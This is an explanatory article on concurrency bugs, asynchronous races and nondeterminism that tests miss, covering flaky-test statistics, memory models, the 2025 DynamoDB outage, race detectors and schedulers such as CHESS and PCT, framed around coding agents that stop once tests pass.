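# AI-written code whose errors tests do not reveal: concurrency, asynchronous ordering and nondeterminism

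## What are concurrency errors, and why do they appear only on some runs?

A concurrent program has several activities under way at once. For example, a web server answers hundreds of visitors at the same time, and a phone app downloads a file while its user scrolls. These activities share things, such as a number in memory or a row in a database, and the outcome can depend on which activity reaches them first. A concurrency error is a mistake that does damage only when the activities take effect in an unlucky order. An unchanged program can therefore work on one run and fail on the next, even with the same input. The possibility that a program can behave differently on different runs with the same input is called *nondeterminism*.

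People find concurrent programs hard to write, and they now have AI do some of the writing. A language model is a program, trained on enormous quantities of text and source code, that produces new text or code on request. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps, and it commonly stops once the tests pass. Stopping there is sensible for an ordinary program but much less so for a concurrent one, as a small example shows.

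### Two threads and a counter

A thread is a sequence of instructions that the computer carries out in order. One program can start many threads, and they all read and write the same memory. On a chip with several cores, the threads run at the same time. On a single core, the operating system switches between them at moments the programmer does not choose.

Suppose the memory holds a counter, currently 0, and two threads each add 1 to it. In the source code this is a single line, but it amounts to three steps: load the counter into a private register, increment the register, store the result back. Afterwards the counter should hold 2. Here is one way for it to end up holding 1:

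| Step | Thread A | Thread B | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loads 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | loads 0 | 0 |
| 3 | increments to 1 | | 0 |
| 4 | stores 1 | | 1 |
| 5 | | increments to 1 | 1 |
| 6 | | stores 1 | 1 |

The table shows one *schedule* (or *interleaving*), which is an order in which the steps of concurrent threads, tasks or machines take effect. Each thread's own steps stay in sequence, so choosing which three of the six slots belong to thread A fixes the whole schedule, and there are C(6,3) = 20 possible schedules. The total is correct only if one thread loads after the other has stored. Because the load is a thread's first step and the store is its last, one thread must finish before the other begins. Only 2 of the 20 schedules meet that condition, and the other 18 lose an increment.

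On that count the program ought to fail nine times out of ten, and anyone who tries it will find that it almost never does. The reason is that schedules are not equally likely. The three steps take something like a nanosecond, while starting a thread takes microseconds, so the first thread has usually finished before the second gets going. (Put the increment in a loop that runs a million times and the losses become obvious, because now the threads really do overlap.)

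*Relaxed Memory* (Sewell and Flur, 2026) reports measurements of an even smaller program. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One thread writes 1 to x and then reads y; the other writes 1 to y and then reads x. With two steps each there are six schedules, and in four of them both writes come before both reads, so both threads read 1. If the six schedules were equally likely, both threads would read 1 in two thirds of runs. In a million runs on a typical x86 processor (the Intel and AMD family), this happened 54 times, even though the test program tries to start both threads together. In nearly all the other runs, the result looked as if one thread had run entirely before the other. Another 14 runs gave a result, explained below, that none of the six schedules can produce.

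The number of possible schedules also grows very fast with the number of steps. Two threads with ten steps each have C(20,10) = 184,756 possible schedules, and real threads take millions of steps. Each test run tries only one schedule, most likely a common one, so a bad schedule can take years to appear.

The usual fix for the counter is a *lock*, an object that only one thread can hold at a time. A thread that tries to take a lock already in use has to wait. If both threads take the same lock before loading and release it after storing, the 18 bad schedules become impossible. This is hard in practice because the programmer has to take the right lock around the right steps everywhere, and forgetting one has no visible effect on most runs.

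### One thread is enough

Plenty of programs avoid threads, and some programmers conclude that they have avoided races too. Most JavaScript code, for example, runs on an *event loop*: a single thread works through a queue of tasks, running each one until it has to wait for something slow, such as a reply over the network, and then turning to the next task that is ready. The keyword `await` marks the places where a task may pause. Between two awaits nothing else can run, so the counter example, as it stands, is safe. This is not:

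```
async function deposit(amount) {
  const old = balance;         // read
  await recordInLog(amount);   // pause: other tasks may run here
  balance = old + amount;      // write
}
```

Say the balance is 100, and deposits of 50 and 30 arrive together. The first task reads 100 and pauses, and then the second does the same. The first resumes and writes 150, then the second resumes and writes 130. The customer has lost 50, even though the program has only one thread. A test that makes one deposit, waits for it to finish and then makes the other passes every time, because the second deposit never arrives during the first one's pause.

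The pattern can occur in a single line. ESLint, a tool that scans JavaScript for suspicious code, gives this example in the documentation for its *require-atomic-updates* rule: `totalLength += await getPageLength(pageNum)`. JavaScript reads the old total before it waits for the page length, although the line appears to fetch the length first. Two simultaneous calls therefore start from the same old total, and the result includes the length of only one page instead of both. The fix is to wait for the length first, then read and update the total with no wait in between.

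### The kinds of error

Both examples are *race conditions*, errors that depend on the order of events. The counter also contains a *data race*, which is two unsynchronised accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write. The deposit code has no data race because it runs on a single thread, which never makes two accesses at once. The blog post *Race Condition vs. Data Race* points out that even people who work on the subject often confuse the two terms.

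Its central example is a bank transfer function that has no data race, because every access to an account is protected. The function takes exclusive access to read the source account's balance, then releases that access. It does the same to add money to the destination, and again to subtract money from the source. Suppose an account holds 100 and two threads each transfer 80 out of it. If both read the balance before either subtracts, both transfers go ahead and the account ends at −60. To prevent this, the function would have to protect the whole transfer rather than each step separately.

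The opposite case exists as well. If several threads set a flag saying that an account has seen some activity, and nobody reads the flags until the evening, when all the threads have stopped, then the unprotected writes are data races that need not cause any wrong result. (Need not, rather than cannot: C and C++ assign no meaning at all to a program with a data race, so a compiler is free to do something surprising with it.)

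Data races are still worth checking for, partly because a tool can look for them without a description of what the program is meant to do. Race detectors only need to monitor memory accesses. But a tool can report the overdrawn account as an error only if somebody has stated that balances may not go below zero.

These errors can also be sorted by what the programmer intended. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from four large open-source programs: the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the browser suite Mozilla and the office suite OpenOffice. Of the 74 bugs that were not deadlocks, 72 belonged to at least one of two groups.

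In an *atomicity violation*, another thread interrupts steps that were meant to happen as one unit. The counter, the deposit and the transfer are all examples. In a MySQL case, one thread checked that a pointer was not empty, a second thread then emptied it, and the server crashed when the first thread used it.

An *order violation* occurs when one operation is supposed to happen before another, but the code doesn't enforce that order. In Mozilla, one thread created a second thread and stored a reference to it, which the second thread then used. Occasionally, the second thread tried to use the reference before the first had stored it. This mistake is easy to make because it seems obvious that a creator comes before the thing it creates. Locks alone often don't help, because a lock stops two threads from running the protected code at the same time but doesn't determine which goes first.

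The remaining 31 bugs were *deadlocks*, in which threads wait for one another and none can proceed. For example, thread A holds lock 1 and waits for lock 2, while thread B holds lock 2 and waits for lock 1. If A gets both locks before B tries to take either, no deadlock occurs, so deadlocks also depend on the schedule. A single thread can also deadlock by waiting for a lock that it already holds.

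Of the 105 bugs that Lu and colleagues studied, 101 needed no more than two threads. Forcing a particular order on at most four memory accesses (or, for deadlocks, lock operations) made about 92% of the bugs appear every time. The errors are usually small and perfectly repeatable under the right schedule, but they appear only on some runs because the schedule varies.

Newer evidence from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, supports much the same conclusion. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed 200 concurrency bugs by hand, and one or two threads were enough to trigger 197 of them. About half were atomicity violations and a quarter were deadlocks. One atomicity violation, in code that handles encrypted network connections, followed the same pattern as the bank transfer. Two threads shared a count of unfinished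 jobs, and both used special instructions that make a single access indivisible. But one thread could read the count just after the other had lowered it to zero and before the other had announced that the work was complete. The first thread then reset the signal that the announcement was about to use, and the connection broke.

Hardware interrupts can cause bad schedules in the kernel, a problem ordinary programs mostly don't have. An interrupt can stop a running thread at almost any instruction to run an urgent routine, and 55 of the 200 bugs appeared only if an interrupt arrived at the wrong moment. The concurrency bugs whose introduction Gong and colleagues could date lasted 1,258 days on average before a fix, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general. Only 7.5% of the concurrency bugs came with instructions for reproducing the failure.

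### Results that no schedule explains

In the remaining 14 runs in a million, both threads read 0. No interleaving can produce this result, because each thread writes 1 to its own variable before it reads the other's. Whichever write comes first, the other thread's read comes later and would return 1.

A write can take time to become visible to other threads. *Hardware Memory Models* (2021) describes an x86 machine as a set of processors, each with its own queue of outgoing writes. A processor puts a write in its queue and moves on to the next instruction before the write reaches shared memory. A read checks the processor's own queue and then shared memory, but never another processor's queue. So the first thread can queue its write to x and read y as 0, while the second queues its write to y and reads x as 0, because neither write has reached memory yet. This is the *store-buffering* example,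 and some classic methods of keeping two threads from running the same code at once depend on the same steps. Each thread sets a flag, checks that the other's flag is not set, and enters the shared code. With store buffering, both threads can enter because each can check the other's flag before the write that sets it reaches memory.

A *memory model* is the set of rules for the order in which one processor core may see another's writes. The intuitive model is sequential consistency, which Leslie Lamport described in 1979 and in which every result comes from some interleaving. According to Sewell and Flur, no major multiprocessor architecture provides it today, and neither do C, C++ or Java, because programs run faster without it. Where programmers need that order, they can put a *barrier* between the write and the read in each thread. This instruction makes the processor empty its queue before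 it continues.

The amount of reordering depends on the chip. On the Arm processor of an iPhone 7, both threads read 0 in about 7.1 million of 1.2 billion runs, or roughly one in 170, compared with one in 70,000 on the x86 machine. Arm chips also permit reorderings that x86 chips rule out. Suppose one thread writes some data and then sets a "done" flag, while another waits for the flag and then reads the data. If the compiler translates each step directly and in order, this always works on x86. On Arm or IBM's POWER processors, the second thread can see the flag set and still read the old data. A developer could run that program any number of times on an x86 laptop without seeing this failure, which could still occur on an Arm server.

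Even a new processor model in the same family can expose an old bug. In 1997 the developers of the operating system Plan 9 moved it to Intel's Pentium Pro and found that some synchronisation code failed because of store buffering. An Intel architect told them that earlier chips could in theory have failed the same way, but that the new one had longer queues, which made the failure more frequent. Gong and colleagues report the same kind of kernel bug in code for PowerPC processors. Two processors each marked themselves as done and then checked whether all were done. Each could read an outdated value for the other, in which case both failed to reset the watchdog timer. The fix was to add a barrier between marking and checking.

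Avoiding data races also makes a program easier to reason about. With some care, one can show that a program without data races behaves the same under any memory model, so its author can go back to thinking in terms of schedules.

### Between machines

Separate machines don't share memory, so they coordinate through messages, which can arrive late or out of order. The schedule therefore also includes the order in which messages arrive, and delays can reach seconds or minutes instead of nanoseconds.

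AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 outage of a large part of Amazon's cloud to a race condition in the system that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. Three independent copies of a program called the "DNS Enactor" apply plans that list the current addresses. Each copy checks once, at the start, that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and then applies the plan to the endpoints one at a time.

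On the night of the outage, one copy was unusually slow. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on an outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that old plan while it was in use. This removed every address for the service and left the system in a state that operators had to correct by hand. DynamoDB was disrupted for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted until the next afternoon.

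Each update was a proper transaction, and there was no shared memory to have a data race in. The error was the one in the deposit function at a larger scale, where a process reads something, is delayed, and then acts on what it read. The defect had been in the system all along but was harmless as long as the Enactors were quick.

### Flaky tests and other sources of variation

Sometimes a test does hit a bad schedule and fails, then passes on the next run. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code is called a *flaky test*. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined repairs to such tests in Apache Software Foundation projects and identified the cause in 161 cases. In 74 of them, the test started something in the background and did not properly wait for it. One test started a server, waited two seconds and then checked that the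 server was up, so it could fail on a busy machine. Another 32 cases came from threads interfering with one another, and in 10 of those the test failed because of a real bug in the program being tested.

Concurrency is not the only reason for a result to vary:

- Timing: a test that reads the system clock may fail only when midnight passes during the run.
- Random seeds: one test that Luo and colleagues examined failed only if a random one-byte number came out as exactly 0.
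- Floating-point summation order: computers round after each addition, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and threads that add up partial results in varying order give varying totals.
- Unordered collections: a program that loops over a set may get the elements in a different order next time.

*Systemic Flakiness* (2025) uses a dataset of 10,000 test-suite runs from 24 Java projects. The dataset contains 810 flaky tests and took more than five years of computing time to produce.

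## How much does a passing test prove?

If a program does the same thing on every run, one passing test shows that it will always pass that test with that input. A passing run of a concurrent program is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one schedule caused no failure. The less often a bad schedule comes up, the weaker the evidence is, and the relation is easy to calculate.

### What repetition buys

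Suppose each run of a test independently has the same probability p of hitting a bad schedule and failing. Then n runs in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p = 1/1000, ten runs all pass with probability 0.999^10, or about 99%, so ten passes give a developer almost no evidence that the bug is absent.

By a common convention, n clean runs rule out a failure probability of p per run "at 95% confidence" if a fault that frequent would leave such a clean record no more than 5% of the time. This requires (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the minimum is roughly 3/p. For p = 1/1000, that is about 3,000 runs.

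| Chance of failure per run | 10 runs all pass | 100 runs all pass | 1,000 runs all pass | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

Coding agents commonly stop after a single clean run. At 95% confidence, that run rules out only faults that appear on at least 95% of runs.

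(95% confidence is not a 95% chance that the program is right. That also depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the code is correct and that it has a fault with p = 1/1000. By Bayes' rule, ten clean runs lower the probability of the fault from 50% to 49.7%, and 3,000 clean runs lower it to 4.7%.)

A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 test runs. At that rate, it would cause about a thousand failures a day in a service that handles ten million daily requests.

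### How rare the failures are

Chances this small are common in real test suites. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of Qiskit, an open-source library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. This took about 70 years of processor time. Of roughly 27,000 tests, 62 sometimes passed and sometimes failed, with a median failure rate of nine in 10,000. Not all of these are concurrency errors, because quantum software has other sources of variation, such as randomised algorithms, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause.

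Four of the 62 tests had a measured failure rate of one in 10,000, the lowest the experiment could detect. Because their true rates might be even lower, Kim and colleagues calculate that someone should plan on about 169,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure again.

They also cite an earlier experiment that ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each. Ten reruns would have exposed about 26% of the flaky tests, a hundred 45%, and a thousand 67%. Each tenfold increase in reruns exposed about another fifth of the flaky tests, as one would expect if failure rates span several orders of magnitude.

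*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how many reruns expose a flaky test. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) report the estimate in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* as about 170 reruns for 95% confidence. By the 3/p rule, that is enough to expose a test that fails nearly 2% of the time. But the estimate uses failure rates from tests already found to be flaky during the study, so it leaves out any fault too rare to have appeared. About 170 reruns is therefore reasonable for catching typical flaky tests but too few to rule out a rare race.

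### Why the formula is optimistic

The formula needs independent runs and a constant p, and real test runs satisfy neither condition.

Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran Java test suites 4,000 times each. One of the tests starts a server and has to finish within 1.5 seconds. It failed 39.1% of the time when run alone and 10.9% of the time when run as part of its suite, where the rate ranged from 0% to 20.1% depending on the order of the tests. The rates differ because Java translates heavily used code into a faster form while a program is running. If earlier tests have already triggered that translation, the server starts quickly enough.

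The test tool chose the order from properties of the file system, so one machine may keep using the same order. A developer whose machine used the harmless order could have seen a hundred clean runs. If the runs had been independent, with the average failure rate of 10.9%, the chance of that would have been about one in 100,000. The formula would therefore have given great confidence in a test that fails one time in five under another order.

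Running many different tests doesn't necessarily help. In the 24 Java projects studied in *Systemic Flakiness*, 75% of the flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. The main causes were intermittent network problems and unstable outside services. If thirteen such tests pass together while the network and services are working, that may amount to only one observation.

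Each thread can run undisturbed on its own core when a machine is idle, but on a busy machine the operating system keeps interrupting threads to share out the cores, which makes some otherwise rare schedules common. Leal and colleagues ran Python tests with Shaker, a tool that runs other work to compete with the test for processor time and memory. One test sends two web requests through a program that records them in the background, then checks that both were recorded. It passed all 100 runs without the extra load and failed 51 of 100 with it. The 100 passes rule out a failure rate above about 3% on the idle machine, but the rate under load was about 17 times that limit.

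Running tests under stress does not always expose more flaky tests than simply rerunning them. Of the 137 known flaky tests that Leal and colleagues ran both ways, stress exposed 51 and plain reruns exposed 49, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of the 31 tests with a known type of cause, 25 depended on random numbers or the network, which competition for the processor barely affects. In an earlier evaluation on Android apps, Shaker exposed 95% of flaky tests and plain reruns exposed 37.5%, so the benefit of stress seems to depend on how many of the failures are caused by timing.

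Load affects flaky tests in other languages too. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023) covers 52 projects in Java, JavaScript and Python and reports that 46.5% of the flaky tests failed at different rates depending on the processor time and memory available. Kim and colleagues saw the same effect by accident. Qiskit's developers told them they were running more tests in parallel than the project normally does, and flakiness decreased when the researchers ran fewer at once.

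**Hardware.** Only 62 of the 137 Python tests gave inconsistent results on Leal and colleagues' machine, although earlier researchers had seen every one of them both pass and fail. Part of the difference may come from running each test apart from the rest of its suite. Gong and colleagues found that 45% of their 200 Linux kernel concurrency bugs cannot occur in the virtual machines used by Syzbot, the leading automated testing service for the kernel, because the bugs need devices or settings that those machines lack. The chance of triggering such a bug is zero during testing and positive elsewhere, so no number of clean runs is evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere. Among the 85 bugs whose discovery Gong and colleagues could trace, people had found about two thirds by hand.

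Two threads that each add 1 to a shared counter a million times lose many increments if the compiler translates the loop literally. An optimising compiler may replace the whole loop with a single addition of one million. Each thread then loads and stores the counter only once, so the threads rarely collide, but a collision loses a million increments. A developer who tests one build and ships the other has estimated p for the wrong build.

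Programmers often add logging to find out what a program is doing. Writing to the log takes time, and threads may have to wait for each other to use it, so the schedule changes and the fault may vanish. Programmers call such a fault a *heisenbug*, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A post by Orthlieb (1994) quotes the *Hacker's Lexicon*, which defines it as a bug that "disappears or alters its behavior" when someone tries to probe it.

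The effect is real, but it may be less common than its reputation suggests. Rasheed, Dietrich and Tahir (2023), in *On the Effect of Instrumentation on Test Flakiness*, added monitoring, coverage and profiling tools to nine Java programs. In rare cases, the added code made a program's tests flaky. Nine programs is a small sample, and the experiment did not look at hand-written log messages.

### What happens in real software

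Bug reports that Lu and colleagues collected from human-written programs show how hard concurrency bugs can be to reproduce. One Mozilla developer, who worked on the program all day, ran into a particular bug about once a day. Another had seen a bug only once, on a two-processor machine, and never on any other machine. In a third case, the programmers closed the report because they could not reproduce the failure, and fixed the bug only after somebody found a reliable way to trigger it.

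The failures were often obvious when they occurred, since 34 of the 105 bugs could crash the program and 37 could make it hang. The bugs were also simple. They needed few threads and few accesses, and most of those that were not deadlocks (49 of 74) involved only one variable. The others involved several variables that had to agree, such as the start and length of a piece of text. An ordinary test that hit the right schedule would have caught many of these failures. Tools that steer the schedule rely on this, while heavy load only makes the right schedule more likely.

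One MySQL bug appeared only under heavy load. A monitoring thread meant to detect deadlocks shut the server down if any thread waited too long for a lock. With 2,048 threads, long waits were normal and the server kept crashing. A test with only a few threads could have passed every time.

When a failure is rare, it is also hard to tell whether a fix worked. Lu and colleagues found 23 faulty patches among the Mozilla fixes, and six of them had only made the original failure less frequent. You can't tell from a few passing reruns whether a patch has eliminated a failure or only made it rarer.

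Uber's experience suggests how many errors a large set of tests can miss. The ride-hailing company has about 46 million lines of code in Go, a language in which a programmer starts a concurrent task by putting `go` before a function call. Data races had repeatedly brought down important services for hours. Uber then began running its more than 100,000 unit tests every day with Go's race detector switched on. In about six months, the detector reported over 2,000 data races, and 210 engineers fixed 1,011 of them (Chabbi and Ramanathan, 2022, *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang*).

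Uber used its existing tests for this but changed the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether a program's behaviour is right. An ordinary test fails only if a race spoils the result on that run, whereas a race detector reports two memory accesses that synchronisation does not order, even if the result was correct.

In one published example, a function starts a separate task for each customer order, and any task that fails records its error in a shared table under that order's key. Adding an entry can rearrange the table while another task is using it, even though each task uses a different key. Two writes can collide only if two orders fail at nearly the same moment, so a test with a single failing order cannot expose the bug, however often it runs.

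The figure of 2,000 counts detected data races, not failures, and some data races never do any harm. It doesn't include every race in the code, because the detector checks only what the tests execute and its reports vary from run to run. That variation is one reason Chabbi and Ramanathan decided against using the detector to block new code. A race could go undetected when its author submitted it, then turn up during someone else's unrelated change. After Uber had worked through the backlog of reports, about five new races still appeared each day.

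### A million clean runs

A rare schedule led to the outage that started in Amazon's DynamoDB in October 2025. AWS attributed the outage to "unusually high delays" in one of the three Enactors, the programs that keep the database's network addresses up to date. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the delays in a talk, according to an automatic transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors use locks to take turns. An Enactor that fails to get a lock waits and tries again, and normally all three fail about equally often. That night, one Enactor failed several times in a row. By the time it got the lock, its plan was much older than anything the designers had considered, and old enough for the clean-up to delete.

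A second fault then turned a brief failure into a long one. The system also saved a pointer to the plan in use with every update, so that operators could go back to it. Once the clean-up had deleted the plan in use, the code could not handle having nothing to point to, so none of the Enactors could install a newer plan.

Howard said that a unit test of this code might run a million times without producing the sequence. By the 3/p rule, a million clean runs would exclude failure rates above three in a million, but only under the conditions of the test. If the Enactors in the test never fall far behind, the runs don't test what happens when one does. In production, one did fall far behind. AWS had used the locking scheme for years, with the same arrangement in every region, though it is not clear how long the defect had been there.

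Engineers traced the problem to the addresses within 50 minutes. By the time they had restored the addresses, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of those servers. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once and fell so far behind that its attempts timed out before they could finish, which helps explain why other services took much longer to recover than the database. The same race could have happened in any region, so AWS switched off the address automation worldwide, and it took until 28 October to deploy the fix everywhere.

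### Can testing find these errors at all?

Testing can find some concurrency errors. Thirteen of the 62 flaky Qiskit tests failed on more than a tenth of runs, and the test of the recording program failed on half of its runs once the machine was busy. Real bugs caused some of the flaky tests that Luo and colleagues examined. If the test itself is sound, a single failure proves that a bad schedule exists, however small p may be.

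Development teams often ignore that proof. According to Howard, when a test fails once, someone usually presses "retry", the test passes, and everyone dismisses the failure as a temporary glitch. Lam and colleagues note that Google reruns a failed test ten times to see whether it will pass. This is a sensible way to separate flaky failures from newly broken code, provided that somebody investigates the flaky ones. If a team accepts any test that passes at least once in eleven attempts, a race that makes half of all runs fail will be missed 2,047 times out of 2,048, assuming the runs are independent.

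Teams usually don't know how strong the evidence from passing runs is. A clean record puts an upper bound on p, the chance that a run fails, but only for one machine, one load and one build, and users will run the program under others. A team can estimate a test's power by planting a known race, for example by removing a lock, and counting how often the test catches it. If the test misses the planted race in a thousand runs, a thousand clean runs of the original program are poor evidence that it has no such race. If the test catches it every time, clean runs of the original are good evidence that no lock is missing in that place, but much weaker evidence that there is no different kind of error elsewhere.

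## Which checks go beyond ordinary tests, and what does each miss?

The race detector used at Uber changed the oracle, which is how a test recognizes an error, but left the schedule to chance. Other checks control the schedule, and some don't run the program. Depending on the check, a clean result can cover anything from a single run to every schedule on every input. The two-thread counter is small enough to try every check on.

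### Race detectors

The race detectors in everyday use rest on a relation called *happens-before*, which orders the events of a run by synchronisation rather than by the clock. Al Thokair, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Race Detection with O(1) Samples*, define it for threads that use locks. An event e happens before a later event f if any of these is true:

- the same thread performs both;
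- e releases a lock and f acquires it;
- e happens before some third event, which happens before f.

The two accesses in a data race are unsynchronised in exactly this sense: neither happens before the other.

To check this while the program runs, the detector keeps a *vector clock* for each thread, a list with one number per thread. Say thread A's clock starts at (1, 0) and thread B's at (0, 1), and A finishes all three steps before B begins. The counter ends at 2 and an ordinary test passes. But the detector has stamped A's store with (1, 0), and when B loads the counter, the detector compares that stamp with B's clock, (0, 1). It reports a race because the stamp's first number is larger than B's, which means no synchronisation connects A's store to B's load.

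With a lock added, the detector copies A's clock to the lock when A releases it. When B acquires the lock, B's clock takes the larger number in each position and becomes (1, 1). Both numbers are at least as large as those in (1, 0), so the detector reports no race. Without the lock, it reports the race on all 20 schedules, including the 2 that give the right total, so the first run reveals a fault that an ordinary test would almost never hit.

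ThreadSanitizer is the standard tool of this kind for C and C++. Before each memory access, the compiler inserts a call that looks up that location's recent history. According to LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* documentation, programs typically take 5 to 15 times as long to run and use 5 to 10 times as much memory. *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection* (Paznikov, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) reports a 9.6-fold slowdown for the browser Chromium. Many of the inserted calls are unnecessary, such as those for memory that only one thread can reach. Paznikov and colleagues changed the compiler to omit such calls, which removed up to 91% of the inserted calls in some programs, though Chromium ran only 1.14 to 1.25 times as fast as before. Their changes are being added to ThreadSanitizer.

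A clean report covers only code that ran, as the documentation for Go's *race detector* warns, and even there it can miss races. ThreadSanitizer stores only a few recent accesses to each memory location, so it can discard the first access in a race before the second occurs. It may also miss races or report false ones if part of a program comes from a library compiled without the extra calls.

Incidental synchronisation can hide a race too. Suppose thread A updates the counter without a lock and then takes a lock to write a log entry, while thread B writes its log entry under the same lock and then updates the counter. If A logs first, its release of the log lock happens before B's acquisition, so A's update happens before B's and the detector reports nothing. If B logs first, nothing orders the two updates and the detector reports the race. *Predictive* detectors would catch the race either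 way, because they check whether some permissible reordering of the observed run contains one. This check is NP-complete in general, as *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms to Predict Short Races* (2026) notes, so practical algorithms look only for certain kinds of race.

Two newer developments aim to produce more varied schedules and reduce overhead. ThreadSanitizer has an optional setting, Adaptive Delay, that pauses threads at synchronisation points to produce less common schedules. Al Thokair and colleagues built a detector that examines a fixed number of events however long the run is. It is very likely to find a race if the run would need many changes to become race-free. A run with one isolated race needs few changes, so the guarantee does not cover the rare faults that testers would most like to catch.

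Even a perfect race detector would report nothing about the deposit function or the bank transfer, because neither contains a data race. ThreadSanitizer can also catch some potential deadlocks, because it warns when threads take the same two locks in opposite orders, even if the run did not deadlock.

### Taking control of the schedule

A *controlled scheduler* runs one thread at a time and chooses which thread runs next at each switching point. It records these choices, so a developer can replay a failing run.

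CHESS, a tool from Microsoft Research, systematically tries different thread schedules. It runs a test once and records every point where a different thread could have run. Then it reruns the test, repeating the same schedule up to one of those points and switching to a different thread there. It continues this process until it has tried every choice or runs out of time. There are usually far too many schedules to try them all, so CHESS starts with those that have few *preemptions*, which are interruptions of a thread that could have continued.

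With no preemptions, the counter has two schedules, A then B or B then A, and both give 2. Allowing one preemption adds four schedules, in which one thread stops after its load or its increment while the other runs to completion. All four lose an increment. Limiting preemptions rules out a much larger share of schedules in longer programs. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 schedules, of which only 182 have two preemptions or fewer.

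*Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues) reports that two preemptions were enough to reproduce some very serious bugs. One was in a Microsoft library whose nightly tests repeated each scenario hundreds to millions of times. A test that had passed for months hung one night, then passed on every rerun. The paper's tool, CHESS, found a deadlock after trying 6,737 thread schedules in just over twenty seconds.

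Thomson, Donaldson and Betts point out in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers* that if CHESS finishes every schedule with at most c preemptions, any bug it missed needs at least c + 1. Unlike a count of clean runs, this bound doesn't depend on how busy the machine was, but it does depend on the test's input and on where CHESS can switch threads. CHESS normally switches at synchronisation operations, and the unlocked counter has none between its load and its store. To switch there, CHESS can run a race detector during the first few runs and add the accesses it flags as switching points.

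### Random schedules with a guarantee

Calculating how likely repeated test runs are to expose a bug requires p, the chance that one run fails, which is normally unknown. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, by Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, describes *probabilistic concurrency testing* (PCT), a random scheduler that provides a lower limit for p.

The limit depends on a bug's *depth*, d, the smallest number of ordering constraints that is sure to trigger it. If one thread uses an object before another creates it, the bug has depth 1. The counter bug has depth 2 because it needs both A to load before B stores and B to load before A stores. A deadlock over two locks also has depth 2.

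For a program with n threads and at most k steps, PCT works like this:

1. Give the threads different priorities at random, all of them d or higher.
2. Pick d − 1 step numbers at random between 1 and k.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is not waiting for something. At the first of the chosen steps, drop the running thread's priority to 1; at the second, drop it to 2; and so on.

The counter has six steps (k = 6), and PCT picks one at random at which to interrupt the running thread. If it picks step 1 or 2, the first thread is interrupted before it stores its result, the other thread runs to the end, and an increment is lost. If it picks any later step, the total is correct. PCT therefore exposes the bug in a third of its runs.

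Each run is guaranteed to find a given bug of depth d with probability at least 1/(n·k^(d−1)). Roughly, the thread that has to wait gets the lowest priority with probability 1/n, and each priority change falls on the right step with probability 1/k. For the counter, this lower bound is 1/12. The actual probability is 1/3 because more than one combination of choices exposes the bug.

For two threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, the guaranteed chance of exposing the bug is 1/(2 × 1000) = 1/2000 per run, so by the 3/p rule about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance. The runs are independent because the tool draws new random numbers each time, and the guarantee holds on an idle laptop as well as on a busy server. It weakens quickly with depth, falling to one in two million at depth 3, which calls for about six million runs.

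PCT's guarantee also weakens as programs get longer. A test of the Firefox browser had 12 threads and about 3 million relevant steps, so the guaranteed chance of finding a bug at depth (d) 2 would be one in 36 million. PCT still found a new bug in that test with d set to 1, where the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of steps.

In practice PCT often does much better than its guarantee. For a known bug in the compression program PBZIP2, the guarantee was about a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the bug on each run, and PCT hit it on 70% of a million runs. A million runs under heavy load without PCT never hit it. PCT made programs run two to three times slower.

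A scheduler that simply flips a coin at every step can do very badly. If a bug appears only when one thread takes 22 steps before the other takes any, coin flips will trigger it about once in four million runs, and PCT on every second run. Real bugs seem to be kinder than that. Thomson and colleagues gave several methods up to 100,000 schedules on each of 49 buggy programs:

| Method | Bugs found, out of 49 |
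|---|---|
| PCT with d = 3 | 48 |
| Plain random choice | 43 |
| Systematic search, fewest preemptions first | 38 |
| Systematic search with no bound | 33 |

Eighteen of the programs were easy, since plain random choice exposed the bug in each at least half the time. The comparison excluded another eight programs because they used networks, several processes or other features that the tools could not control.

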